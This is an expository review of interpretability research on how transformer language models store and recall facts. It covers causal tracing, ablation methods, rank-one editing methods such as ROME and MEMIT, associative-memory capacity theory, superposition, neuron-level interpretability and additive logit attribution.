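# Distributed, redundant and self-repairing storage of facts in transformers

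## What it means for a transformer to store a fact

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. After the words "The Colosseum is in the country of", a good model predicts "Italy" without consulting any document. It computes the answer using its weights, the numbers set during training. No engineer wrote the fact into the network, and it contains no table pairing landmarks with countries, so researchers have to find out by experiment which parts produce the answer. Some results point to a small region, while others suggest that many layers and components contribute, that the network can reach the same answer by more than one route, and that it partly compensates for the loss of a part. This disagreement matters to anyone who wants to correct one outdated fact or remove a dangerous one, because a change in one place may leave other routes open.

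In these studies, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Colosseum, country, Italy). A model counts as having the fact if it produces the attribute when prompted with the subject and relation. This behavioural test reflects a thin notion of knowledge, but experimenters can count the results.

### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. Before the first layer, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens: whole words where these are common, pieces of words otherwise. The name "Pietro Mennea", an example from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, becomes the four tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. Each token then turns into a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, and from there on the model keeps one running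 vector for every token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice:

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here l is the layer number, a is the output of that layer's attention heads, and m is the output of its MLP.

An attention head carries information from one position to another. At the position of "of", the head computes a weight for every position up to that point, forms a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at "of". Information flows only forwards through the text, so the vector at "Colosseum" contains nothing about the later words "country of", and what the network retrieves at "Colosseum" cannot depend on the question. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function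 to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, "of", rescales it, and compares it with a fixed output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result of each comparison is a logit, the model's score for that token as the next one. A last step turns the scores into probabilities. The final vector is a sum of everything that the layers added at that position, and so the logit is a sum too:

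logit(Italy) = Σ (c · u) / σ

In this formula, c runs over the starting vector and the outputs of all heads and MLPs at the last position, u is the output vector for "Italy", and σ is the scale factor from the rescaling step. Each component contributes separately to the score as long as σ is held fixed. Probabilities do not split up this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. This is why most of the numbers reported in this field are logits.

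### How to tell what a component does

The bluntest test is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative and lets the rest of the network run. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt, such as one about the Louvre.

The choice of ablation method affects the result. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and setting an output to zero can give later layers inputs far from any they received in training. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal operation but remove less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt asks for the country of some landmark, the ablation removes the landmark's identity but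 keeps the information that the answer is a country, so a component that supplies that information would appear to have no effect. Resampling is also noisy, because the result depends heavily on which prompt supplies the replacement. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found large differences between them.

Resample ablation is one case of a more general technique, activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with the Colosseum. In their example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces the output of one MLP with the saved version, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is repeated for every MLP. What the experiment can find depends on the pair of prompts. Swapping the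 landmark locates the parts that handle the landmark; swapping "city of" for "country of" locates the parts that select which attribute to recall; swapping English for Italian locates the parts that deal with language.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a run with the wrong subject into a correct run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary, while copying from the correct run into the wrong one (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. If a component C fires when either A or B does, corrupting only one of them has no effect because the other still works, so noising makes both look useless. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so denoising finds both. If C needs A and B together, the pattern reverses and only noising finds them both. An experiment that removes components one at a time therefore misses both routes to a fact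 when either route is enough.

Two measures of importance recur throughout the literature, and McGrath and colleagues define both in the language of causal inference. The direct effect of a component is what its output contributes to the correct logit with every other component held at its original value. For a component at the last position, this is its share c · u / σ of the sum above, and computing it doesn't require running the model again. The total effect is the change in the logit when one ablates the component and lets all later components respond to the altered stream. Ablation also deprives later components of input, which would tend to make the total effect larger than the direct effect. If the total effect is smaller, later components have compensated for part of the loss.

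The direct effect counts only outputs at the last position, since only those enter the final sum. An MLP at "Colosseum" has a direct effect of exactly zero on "Italy", however important it is to the prediction, because all of its influence passes through attention heads that carry information to "of". A low direct effect early in the network is therefore not evidence that a component is unimportant.

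Most of these experiments take their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to grade edits to a model. Each record holds a true triple and a false attribute of the same kind. For example, Pierre Curie's field was physics, and the false attribute is medicine. The record also includes paraphrases of the prompt and prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the true attribute. After an edit meant to make the model give the false attribute, efficacy is the share of cases in which the model now prefers it, generalization is the same share for the paraphrases, and specificity is the share of neighbours that the edit did not affect.

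Studies of recall borrow only the subjects and relations. They usually also discard the prompts that the model gets wrong, which left Geva and colleagues with 1,209 queries for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Findings about recall therefore mostly concern facts that a model recalls correctly from a short English sentence, with answers that can be identified from their first token. Recall may work differently for facts that the model knows less reliably.

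### The standard account of recall

On the usual account, recall takes three steps. First, MLPs in the early and middle layers add information about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Next, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt. Then attention heads in later layers carry the attribute that matches the relation from the subject's position to the end, where it raises the logit of the correct answer. For the Colosseum, the vector at the last token of the name would hold information about Rome, Italy, gladiators and much else, and the words "country of" would determine which of these the heads carry to the end.

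The account leans on a particular reading of the MLP, which Geva, Schuster and colleagues set out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Leaving out minor terms, an MLP computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where f is the non-linear function. One can treat each row of K as a key and the corresponding row of V as a value. The input x activates each key to the degree that it matches, and the output is the sum of the values, weighted by those activations. To see whether the keys respond to anything recognisable, the researchers sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. Some keys responded to fragments ending in a certain word, others to a theme such as television shows, with the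 themes more common in the upper layers.

The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the token that followed its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small share. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys were active on a typical input, and in at least about 68% of examples the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value. The paper that gave the MLP its reputation as a memory had already found that the layer's output blends hundreds of entries, and the patterns it identified were phrases and topics rather than facts about named subjects.

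Meng and colleagues introduced a form of denoising called causal tracing to study how models recall facts. They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model could no longer identify the subject, and then restored single internal states to their clean values. Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token gave a peak gain of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Based on these results, they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts as the model processes the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

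Causal tracing is a sufficiency test. It shows that clean information at this site does much to restore the answer, but it cannot show that the network has no other way to produce it. The effect averaged over 1,000 facts may also peak at a different site from the effect for an individual fact.

Geva and colleagues traced the route from the subject to the answer in GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, several consecutive layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. To examine the enrichment step, they read the subject's vector as if it were the final one and listed its 50 top-scoring tokens.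 For "Iron Man" these included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the upper layers, close to half of the listed tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

For 68.2% of the queries in GPT-2, at least one attention layer carried out the last step by adding to the last position a vector whose top token was the answer. On average, 2.15 layers per query did so. MLPs at the last position did the same for 31.3% of the queries. The attention heads' own weights contained the mapping from subject to attribute for 30.2% of the extractions by attention in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread across about 150 heads. So the study that completed the standard account found factual associations in attention heads as well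 as MLPs, and often in more than one layer for the same question.

It is unclear how far this account extends beyond the GPT family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar peak in the early MLPs. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs helped more than restoring MLP outputs. However, freezing those attention layers in their corrupted state did little harm. Choe and colleagues attributed this to a weakness in the freezing method, and a cruder knockout, which zeroed five layers at a time, did support a leading role for early attention. But the freezing result would also be expected if the information had a second route through the model, making early attention sufficient but not necessary. Their experiments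 do not settle which explanation is right.

### Writing a fact into the weights

If a middle MLP works as a memory, we should be able to write to it. Meng and colleagues tried this with their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It changes only the second matrix, W, of the MLP in one chosen layer, and it needs two vectors to do so.

The key k stands for the subject. To get it, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after various random openings and averages the numbers that reach W at the name's last token. The value v stands for the new attribute. Gradient descent searches for an MLP output that, inserted at the subject's last token, makes the model give the new answer; a penalty keeps the model's completions of "[subject] is a" close to what they were. The edit then sets

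Ŵ = W + (v − Wk) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C records how keys are distributed in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiply both sides by k and everything cancels except v: the edited layer now returns exactly the new value for this subject. For any other key q, the output moves by

(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The update changes the output in the same direction every time, by an amount that depends on how much q overlaps with k. An unrelated subject has little overlap, so its output barely changes. The term C⁻¹ makes the update depend less on directions that many ordinary keys share.

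Two details of the formula affect what such an edit can prove. First, the update has rank one, meaning that it is the product of one column and one row, but it generally changes every number in the matrix, so it is a small change only in the geometric sense. Second, the key contains only the subject, because the relation comes later in the prompt. ROME therefore changes what this layer returns for Pierre Curie whatever the question about him, and it relies on the choice of v to avoid altering what the model says about his nationality or his wife.

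This works well in practice. On 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, edited one at a time, the model gave the new attribute a higher probability than the original in 100.0% of cases and in 96.4% of paraphrases. Specificity was 75.4%, against 78.1% before any edit. Edits generalized best in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that facts are stored there. The results establish that editing one layer is enough to change the answer, but not whether the edit erases the old association or only overrides it.

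Two widely used methods build on ROME. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), writes thousands of facts at once. Its update is Δ = R Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹, where K now holds many keys and R holds the change each key needs. MEMIT spreads the edits about equally across several neighbouring layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the update by a projection matrix P chosen so that ΔP K₀ = 0, where K₀ holds the keys of 100,000 facts to be kept. The layer's output is therefore unchanged for those keys, but this is not guaranteed for others. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the reported editing scores at 2,000 edits and found that performance degraded after about 5,000.

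### Distributed, redundant, self-repairing

Claims that a fact is not stored in one place come in three kinds, which are easy to confuse. An invented example helps to distinguish them. Suppose "Italy" competes with "Greece", whose logit is fixed at 5, and the logit for "Italy" is the sum of contributions from a few components.

In a distributed case, three components each add 2 to the score for "Italy". The total of 6 is enough for the model to answer "Italy", but removing any one component lowers it to 4, and the model answers "Greece" instead. In a redundant case, two components each add 6, so either is enough alone. In a self-repairing case, one component adds 6 and a second adds nothing, but if the first is removed, the second starts adding 4.

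| Case | Intact | One component cut | Direct effect | Total effect | "Italy" still wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Redundant | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Self-repairing | 6 + 0 = 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | No |

When one component of the redundant pair is removed, the answer stays correct, but there is no self-repair. The surviving component's output is unchanged, and the logit drops by the full 6. The self-repairing pair recovers two thirds of the lost logit, but its answer is still wrong. An experimenter who records only whether the answer stays correct will therefore call the redundant fact robust and miss the repair, while one who compares direct with total effects will find the repair but miss the redundancy.

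A distributed fact can be more fragile than a compact one because it has more parts whose loss would destroy it. Being spread out and being hard to remove are different properties, but evidence for one is often cited as evidence for the other.

The literature does not always keep these distinctions. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup components, which become active when another component fails, as the "or" circuit described earlier. This helps explain why such components are hard to find, but both inputs to a plain "or" circuit are on all the time, whereas a backup switches on in response to damage. McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, present self-repair as something beyond redundancy. Real networks may well combine all three. A fact may need several contributions, some of which have substitutes, and some of those substitutes may become active only after a loss.

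### Three meanings of "localized"

The opposite claim, that a fact is localized, is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a simple classifier can recover the attribute from the activations of a few units alone. It can mean that the answer depends causally on a few units, so that intervening on them changes the model's next output. Or it can mean that editing a few weights can change the fact, including in answers to paraphrased prompts, while leaving other facts intact.

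None of these guarantees another. An observer can read Marvel, Ultron and Stark from the vector for "Iron Man" whichever one answers the prompt, and most of what is readable there plays no part in the answer. In the redundant example above, "Italy" could be read from either component, but cutting only one of them would not change the answer. A successful edit shows that a region can override the answer, but the region might be able to do that without having produced the original answer.

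Even within one meaning, a lot depends on what counts as few. A single MLP layer can contain millions of weights. In the model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined, which is small by present standards, the value matrix of one such layer has over four million. The choice of unit matters too, because networks can represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions (superposition), and a fact that looks scattered across neurons may be compact along some other direction.

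The best-known evidence that these meanings differ comes from comparing the layers that causally affect the recall of a fact with the layers where the fact can be edited. ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, and the success of its edits seemed to validate the tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) then compared the two fact by fact and found that tracing results do not predict which layer is best to edit. Later users of these methods have been more careful about what they infer from them. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) relies on the update formulas of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit throughout, but notes that the layer where an editor writes is not necessarily the one where the model stores the fact.

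## Theory: how weights can hold many facts at once

MEMIT can write thousands of facts into a few weight matrices without reserving weights for each fact. The simplest model of how this works is the linear associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. The idea is decades old, and Bietti and colleagues applied it to transformers in 2023.

### One matrix, many facts

As in ROME, each fact i has a key k_i for its subject and a value v_i for its attribute. The memory is the sum of their outer products:

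W = Σ v_i k_iᵀ

Suppose that keys and values have 4,096 entries each and that there are 1,000 facts. Each of the matrix's 16.8 million weights is then a sum of 1,000 terms, one per fact, and each fact contributes a term to all 16.8 million weights. No weight belongs to the Colosseum. But when the Colosseum's key k_j comes in, the matrix returns

W k_j = v_j (k_j · k_j) + Σ_{i≠j} v_i (k_i · k_j)

If the keys have length 1, the first term is exactly the value we want. The second term is interference from the other facts. The interference would be zero if all the keys were at right angles, but a d-dimensional space can hold only d such keys. Random keys overlap a little, and the inner product of two of them is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. With N facts, about N of these small errors add up with random signs, so the interference has a length of about √(N/d). For 1,000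 facts, that is 0.49, or roughly half the length of the value.

The model can usually still find the right value despite this interference, because it only has to pick the best-scoring candidate and the interference points in no particular direction. With 1,000 facts whose values are also random, the right value scores about 1 and the best wrong one rarely passes 0.1. With 100,000 facts, the interference is almost five times as long as the value, but the best wrong candidate still scores only about 0.35. A matrix can therefore hold many more facts than it has dimensions. Training can also improve on the plain sum. If the keys are linearly independent, which is possible for up to d facts, some matrix returns every value with no interference.

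Subtracting v_j k_jᵀ would erase fact j from such a memory, but an editor doesn't know v_j and can observe only W k_j, which includes interference from the other facts. Forcing that output to zero disturbs every fact whose key overlaps with k_j, as a ROME edit does. The damage to each fact is small, but it adds up over many erasures.

If five layers store equal shares of the fact, each layer's matrix contains (1/5) v kᵀ, and the residual stream adds up the five outputs. Erasing the fact exactly in one layer still leaves (4/5) v, or 80% of the signal. Whether the model's answer changes depends on how far the original answer led the alternative. If "Italy" started with a logit of 8 against a fixed 5 for "Greece", one erasure lowers it to 6.4, and "Italy" still wins. Erasing a second layer lowers it to 4.8, and "Greece" wins. If "Italy" started at 6, the first erasure is enough to change the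 answer.

### Superposition

The same arithmetic applies to activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features and then reconstruct the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can represent more features than they have dimensions. They do this by giving overlapping directions to features that are rarely active at the same time. The switch to overlapping directions is abrupt, and the directions settle into regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

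The pentagon shows why this works and when it fails. Its five unit vectors lie in a plane, 72° apart. If only feature 1 is active, the five outputs before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU then set every output except feature 1's to zero. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, their outputs before the bias are only 0.19 each, while that of feature 2, which lies between them, is 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, the network outputs only feature 2, which wasn't active. Superposition therefore relies on features rarely being active together. Facts about named subjects seem well suited to it, since a sentence about the Colosseum seldom mentions Pietro Mennea. However, Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks to real ones.

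Superposition and polysemanticity are often confused, but neurons can be polysemantic (respond to several unrelated things) without superposition, as the title of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. For example, four neurons can represent four features with the directions (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Each feature is spread evenly over all four neurons, so every neuron takes part in every feature. There is still no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and there are no more features than dimensions. Silencing one neuron leaves three of a feature's four entries intact, while projecting out the feature's single direction removes it completely. Measures of how widely a fact is spread therefore depend on the units chosen, such as neurons or directions.

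Directions may not be the right units either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered well for one task but whose sum steered for an unrelated one. If a vector's meaning can change with its length, removing the direction along which a fact was found may remove more than that fact.

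### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the capacity of language models by training them on synthetic facts, and found that they store about two bits per parameter. Choosing one attribute out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, so at this rate such a fact needs six parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters has room for about 1.3 billion of them. The plain sum of outer products is much less efficient, storing about 0.1 bits per weight with 100,000 facts in 16.8 million weights.

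Theorists have since found designs that come much closer to the limit. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani and colleagues, 2024) showed that shallow transformers can reach near-optimal capacity by combining several associative memories. The construction uses fixed random vectors for the subjects and needs roughly as many parameters as there are facts, up to a constant factor. These parameters can be in the attention matrices or in the MLP, so capacity alone is no reason to expect facts only in MLPs. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a formula for the weights of an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts at the optimal rate. The formula requires no training, and the resulting MLP works inside a transformer block.

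These constructions are existence proofs. Garcia and colleagues know exactly how their MLP stores facts because they designed the storage themselves, but gradient descent may arrive at a different arrangement that stores just as much. The measured rate doesn't show which arrangement a trained model uses, because it is an average over all the weights. A model could reach two bits per parameter by giving each fact six weights of its own or by spreading every fact over the whole network.

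### Facts in the subject's vector

In an associative memory, the keys are arbitrary and the matrix does the remembering. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied a different arrangement, in which the subject's own vector contains the answers. They considered N subjects and R relations, with every answer drawn at random from a shared pool of N attributes, and proved that a one-layer transformer can recall all N × R facts with vectors of length

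d = 6R log N + 1

In this construction, a subject's vector consists of R blocks, one per relation, and each block encodes one answer. The MLP reads the relation from the prompt and lets only the matching block through. A version without an MLP also works, using one attention head per relation. The dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects, but storing the facts still takes a similar total number of parameters. These have moved from the MLP to the embedding table, which holds one vector per subject.

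The researchers then trained one-layer networks on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations to see whether gradient descent finds the same solution. With 128 dimensions, the networks learned every fact. When the researchers froze the subjects' vectors at random values, learning 16 relations required 512 dimensions. In the networks with trainable vectors, a linear map for each relation could recover the answer from the subject's vector. The researchers also replaced all the facts by drawing new random answers and computing subject vectors that encoded them, but left the MLP unchanged. Without further training, the network answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly, so its MLP must have learned a general procedure for selecting an attribute.

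Removing the MLP from such a network would destroy its recall of every fact, although the MLP stores none of them. A large drop in recall after an ablation therefore shows that the removed component is necessary, but that component may select the answer rather than store it.

Networks that were too small for their facts often gave the correct answer to a different question about the same subject. With 4,096 subjects, 16 relations and between 24 and 48 dimensions, such answers made up 78% to 84% of errors, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. Networks with frozen vectors made this kind of mistake much less often at similar accuracy (39% of errors against 84% in one comparison), so the pattern helps to tell the two kinds of memory apart.

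The evidence from real language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five of them, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, to predict the answer's output vector from the state at the subject's last token. In the three models tested on Wikipedia facts they knew, the best layer's probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 14% to 18% of the time. The answer was easiest to decode about three quarters of the way through the network. This fits the enrichment step in the standard account, but a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A name like "Pietro Mennea" also has no embedding of its own, so a real model has to build the subject's vector from several tokens, and the facts may reside in the weights that build it.

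### Why keep a spare copy?

These capacity results make redundancy look puzzling. In GPT-2, an average of more than two attention layers per query write the answer at the last position. But in a full network, a second copy of (Colosseum, country, Italy) takes up room that could hold a new fact, and training should favour the new fact.

Part of the explanation may be that spreading a fact across layers causes less interference than storing it whole in one layer. Suppose five layers of the kind described above each have their own random keys for the same 1,000 subjects. If each layer stores 200 of the facts in full, the four layers that don't hold a given fact still receive its subject's key and add noise, and the total interference is 0.49. If each layer instead stores a fifth of every fact, the signals add up while the interference partly cancels, and the total falls to 0.22. Real MLPs have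 non-linear functions that can suppress weak matches, so they may benefit less from spreading.

This arrangement can also be redundant, depending on how full it is. With 100,000 facts, any one of the five layers could pick the right answer almost every time with the other four switched off. With a million facts, the five layers together would still be right almost every time, but a single layer would usually be wrong. A lightly loaded network can therefore be redundant without extra weights, but it loses that redundancy as it fills up. It is hard to say how full a given language model is, because no one can count the facts in its training text.

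Storing several copies of a fact may also help a network answer chained questions, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", in a single pass. In one construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, every layer contains a complete lookup table, because the second step has to happen in a later layer than the first, and layers don't share weights. In another, each subject's vector includes the answers to all possible chains, and its length grows as Rᵏ for chains of k steps. Both constructions store the same fact several times. If the network can write down the intermediate answer and read it back, one copy is enough. A copy that seems redundant in tests with one-step questions might therefore be needed for two-step questions.

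None of these models explains why a component would become active only after another one fails. The trained networks in these capacity experiments have a single layer, so no later layer can respond to the damage.

### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought superposition made individual neurons nearly useless as units of analysis. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. If the standard view is right, removing a neuron to delete one fact will also damage unrelated ones.

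A series of papers challenged this view in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argued that the field had misread its original evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to find in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. He estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In his account, most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's job expands to cover related inputs. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

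Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation is counted and what is considered a single job. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported a more controlled test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected MLPs raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They concluded that most neurons have one dominant role, but acknowledged that some are polysemantic. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their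 neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of these neurons is easy to describe, a fact could still be spread over many of them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. They describe facts as distributed but "still readable".

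Neurons that each stand for one concept can encode far more facts than there are neurons, because a fact can correspond to a combination of them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among MLP neurons, where it would cause too much interference.

But a neuron with a clear meaning can still be a poor target for deletion. Shone and Dunlap describe one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single function, judged by its output, but switching it off to remove the first fact would also weaken the second.

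## Attribution in the intact network: recall as a sum of partial contributions

The capacity results do not show how a trained model arranges its facts. The least disruptive way to investigate this is direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component adds to the correct answer's logit when the model answers a question normally.

### Reading off each component's share

The logit for "Italy" is the sum of the direct effects, (c · u) / σ, of the components at the last position. We can compute them all from one ordinary run on "The Colosseum is in the country of". Researchers often subtract each component's average effect on all logits from its effect on "Italy", because raising every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities.

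A head's share can be split further, because its output is itself a weighted sum over positions in the prompt:

share of a head = Σ α_j (w_j · u) / σ

Here α_j is the head's attention weight on position j, and w_j is the transformed vector it takes from that position. The terms for "The Colosseum" sum to the part of the share that comes from the subject, and the terms for "is in the country of" sum to the part that comes from the relation.

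Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, introduced this split to study factual recall, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. On the Colosseum prompt, one head in layer 23 added 1.26 to "Italy", 0.96 of it from the subject and 0.30 from the relation. Another, in layer 26, added 1.07 to "Italy" but 1.21 to "Rome", so alone it would have given the wrong answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) still uses the technique, scoring heads by what they write to the answer's logit because a head can attend strongly to a word without affecting the answer.

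### Four kinds of contribution

Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations. Existing datasets didn't suit them, partly because many questions have more than one good answer. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" can continue with "Paris" or "France". For each prompt, they also listed other attributes of the subject (for the Colosseum, "Rome" and "ruins") and other possible answers to the question ("Albania", "Egypt"). They could then check whether a component boosts the right answer or a whole category.

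They sorted heads by the ratio between the subject's part and the relation's part of each head's share, averaged over all prompts with the same relation. A head is a subject head for that relation if the subject's part is more than ten times the relation's, and a relation head if the relation's part is more than ten times the subject's. They call the rest mixed heads and concede that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

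| Component | What it favours | Share of the correct logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Attributes of the subject, whatever the question | 18% |
| Relation heads | Possible answers to the question, whatever the subject | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both, often with extra weight on the right answer | 27% |
| MLPs at the last position | Possible answers to the question, whatever the subject | 30% |

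These percentages leave out several components that lower the correct logit. They are also averages over a small dataset, and a head's type can change from one relation to another.

The outputs of relation heads and MLPs are not specific to the subject. When the prompt asked for the country of the Eiffel Tower, the tokens that the MLPs raised most included "Niger", "Georgia", "Zimbabwe" and "Haiti". They raised "France" too, but no more than other countries. Subject heads can extract attributes that the prompt doesn't ask for, and Chughtai and colleagues say that such heads "misfire". One head extracts "basketball" from the vector for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks which country he is from. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of subject heads whose attention to the subject depended on the question, all of them for attributes related to countries. This differs from the standard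 account, in which the relation determines which attribute the heads carry to the end of the prompt.

### Why the sum gets it right

Invented logits for the Colosseum show how such imprecise parts can produce a precise answer:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject side | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Relation side | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The subject side alone would rank "Rome" first, and the relation side alone "Spain". Only "Italy" gets support from both, so it comes first in the sum. The real model's ranking on this prompt shows traces of the same process, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

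Chughtai and colleagues call recall additive if several components each raise the correct logit, their outputs differ in kind, and they reinforce one another on the right answer. The second condition rules out two copies of the same component, so additive recall is different from redundant recall and may even be its opposite. They illustrate additivity with a network that tests whether a number is divisible by six. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by three, and the network outputs yes if the total exceeds 1.5. If either circuit is removed, the total never exceeds 1, so the network gets every multiple of six wrong.

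To check that all four groups matter, the researchers removed only each group's direct contribution to the logits, because later layers might have responded to an ordinary ablation. On country questions, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability) rose from 0.51 to 1.8 without the subject heads and to 4.1 without the relation heads. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 60%, 17% and 2%. The effects varied with the relation. Removing the subject heads increased the loss on sports questions by only 17%, and removing the relation heads increased the loss on questions about a food's main nutrient by only 11%.

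The additive account supports the view that recall is distributed, but it can make the fact itself seem more spread out than it is. The relation side of the table contains no information about the Colosseum, so it would add the same 2 to "Italy" if the question were about the Louvre. In Pythia-2.8b, relation heads and MLPs supply about 54% of the correct logit, and most of that contribution would be there for any subject.

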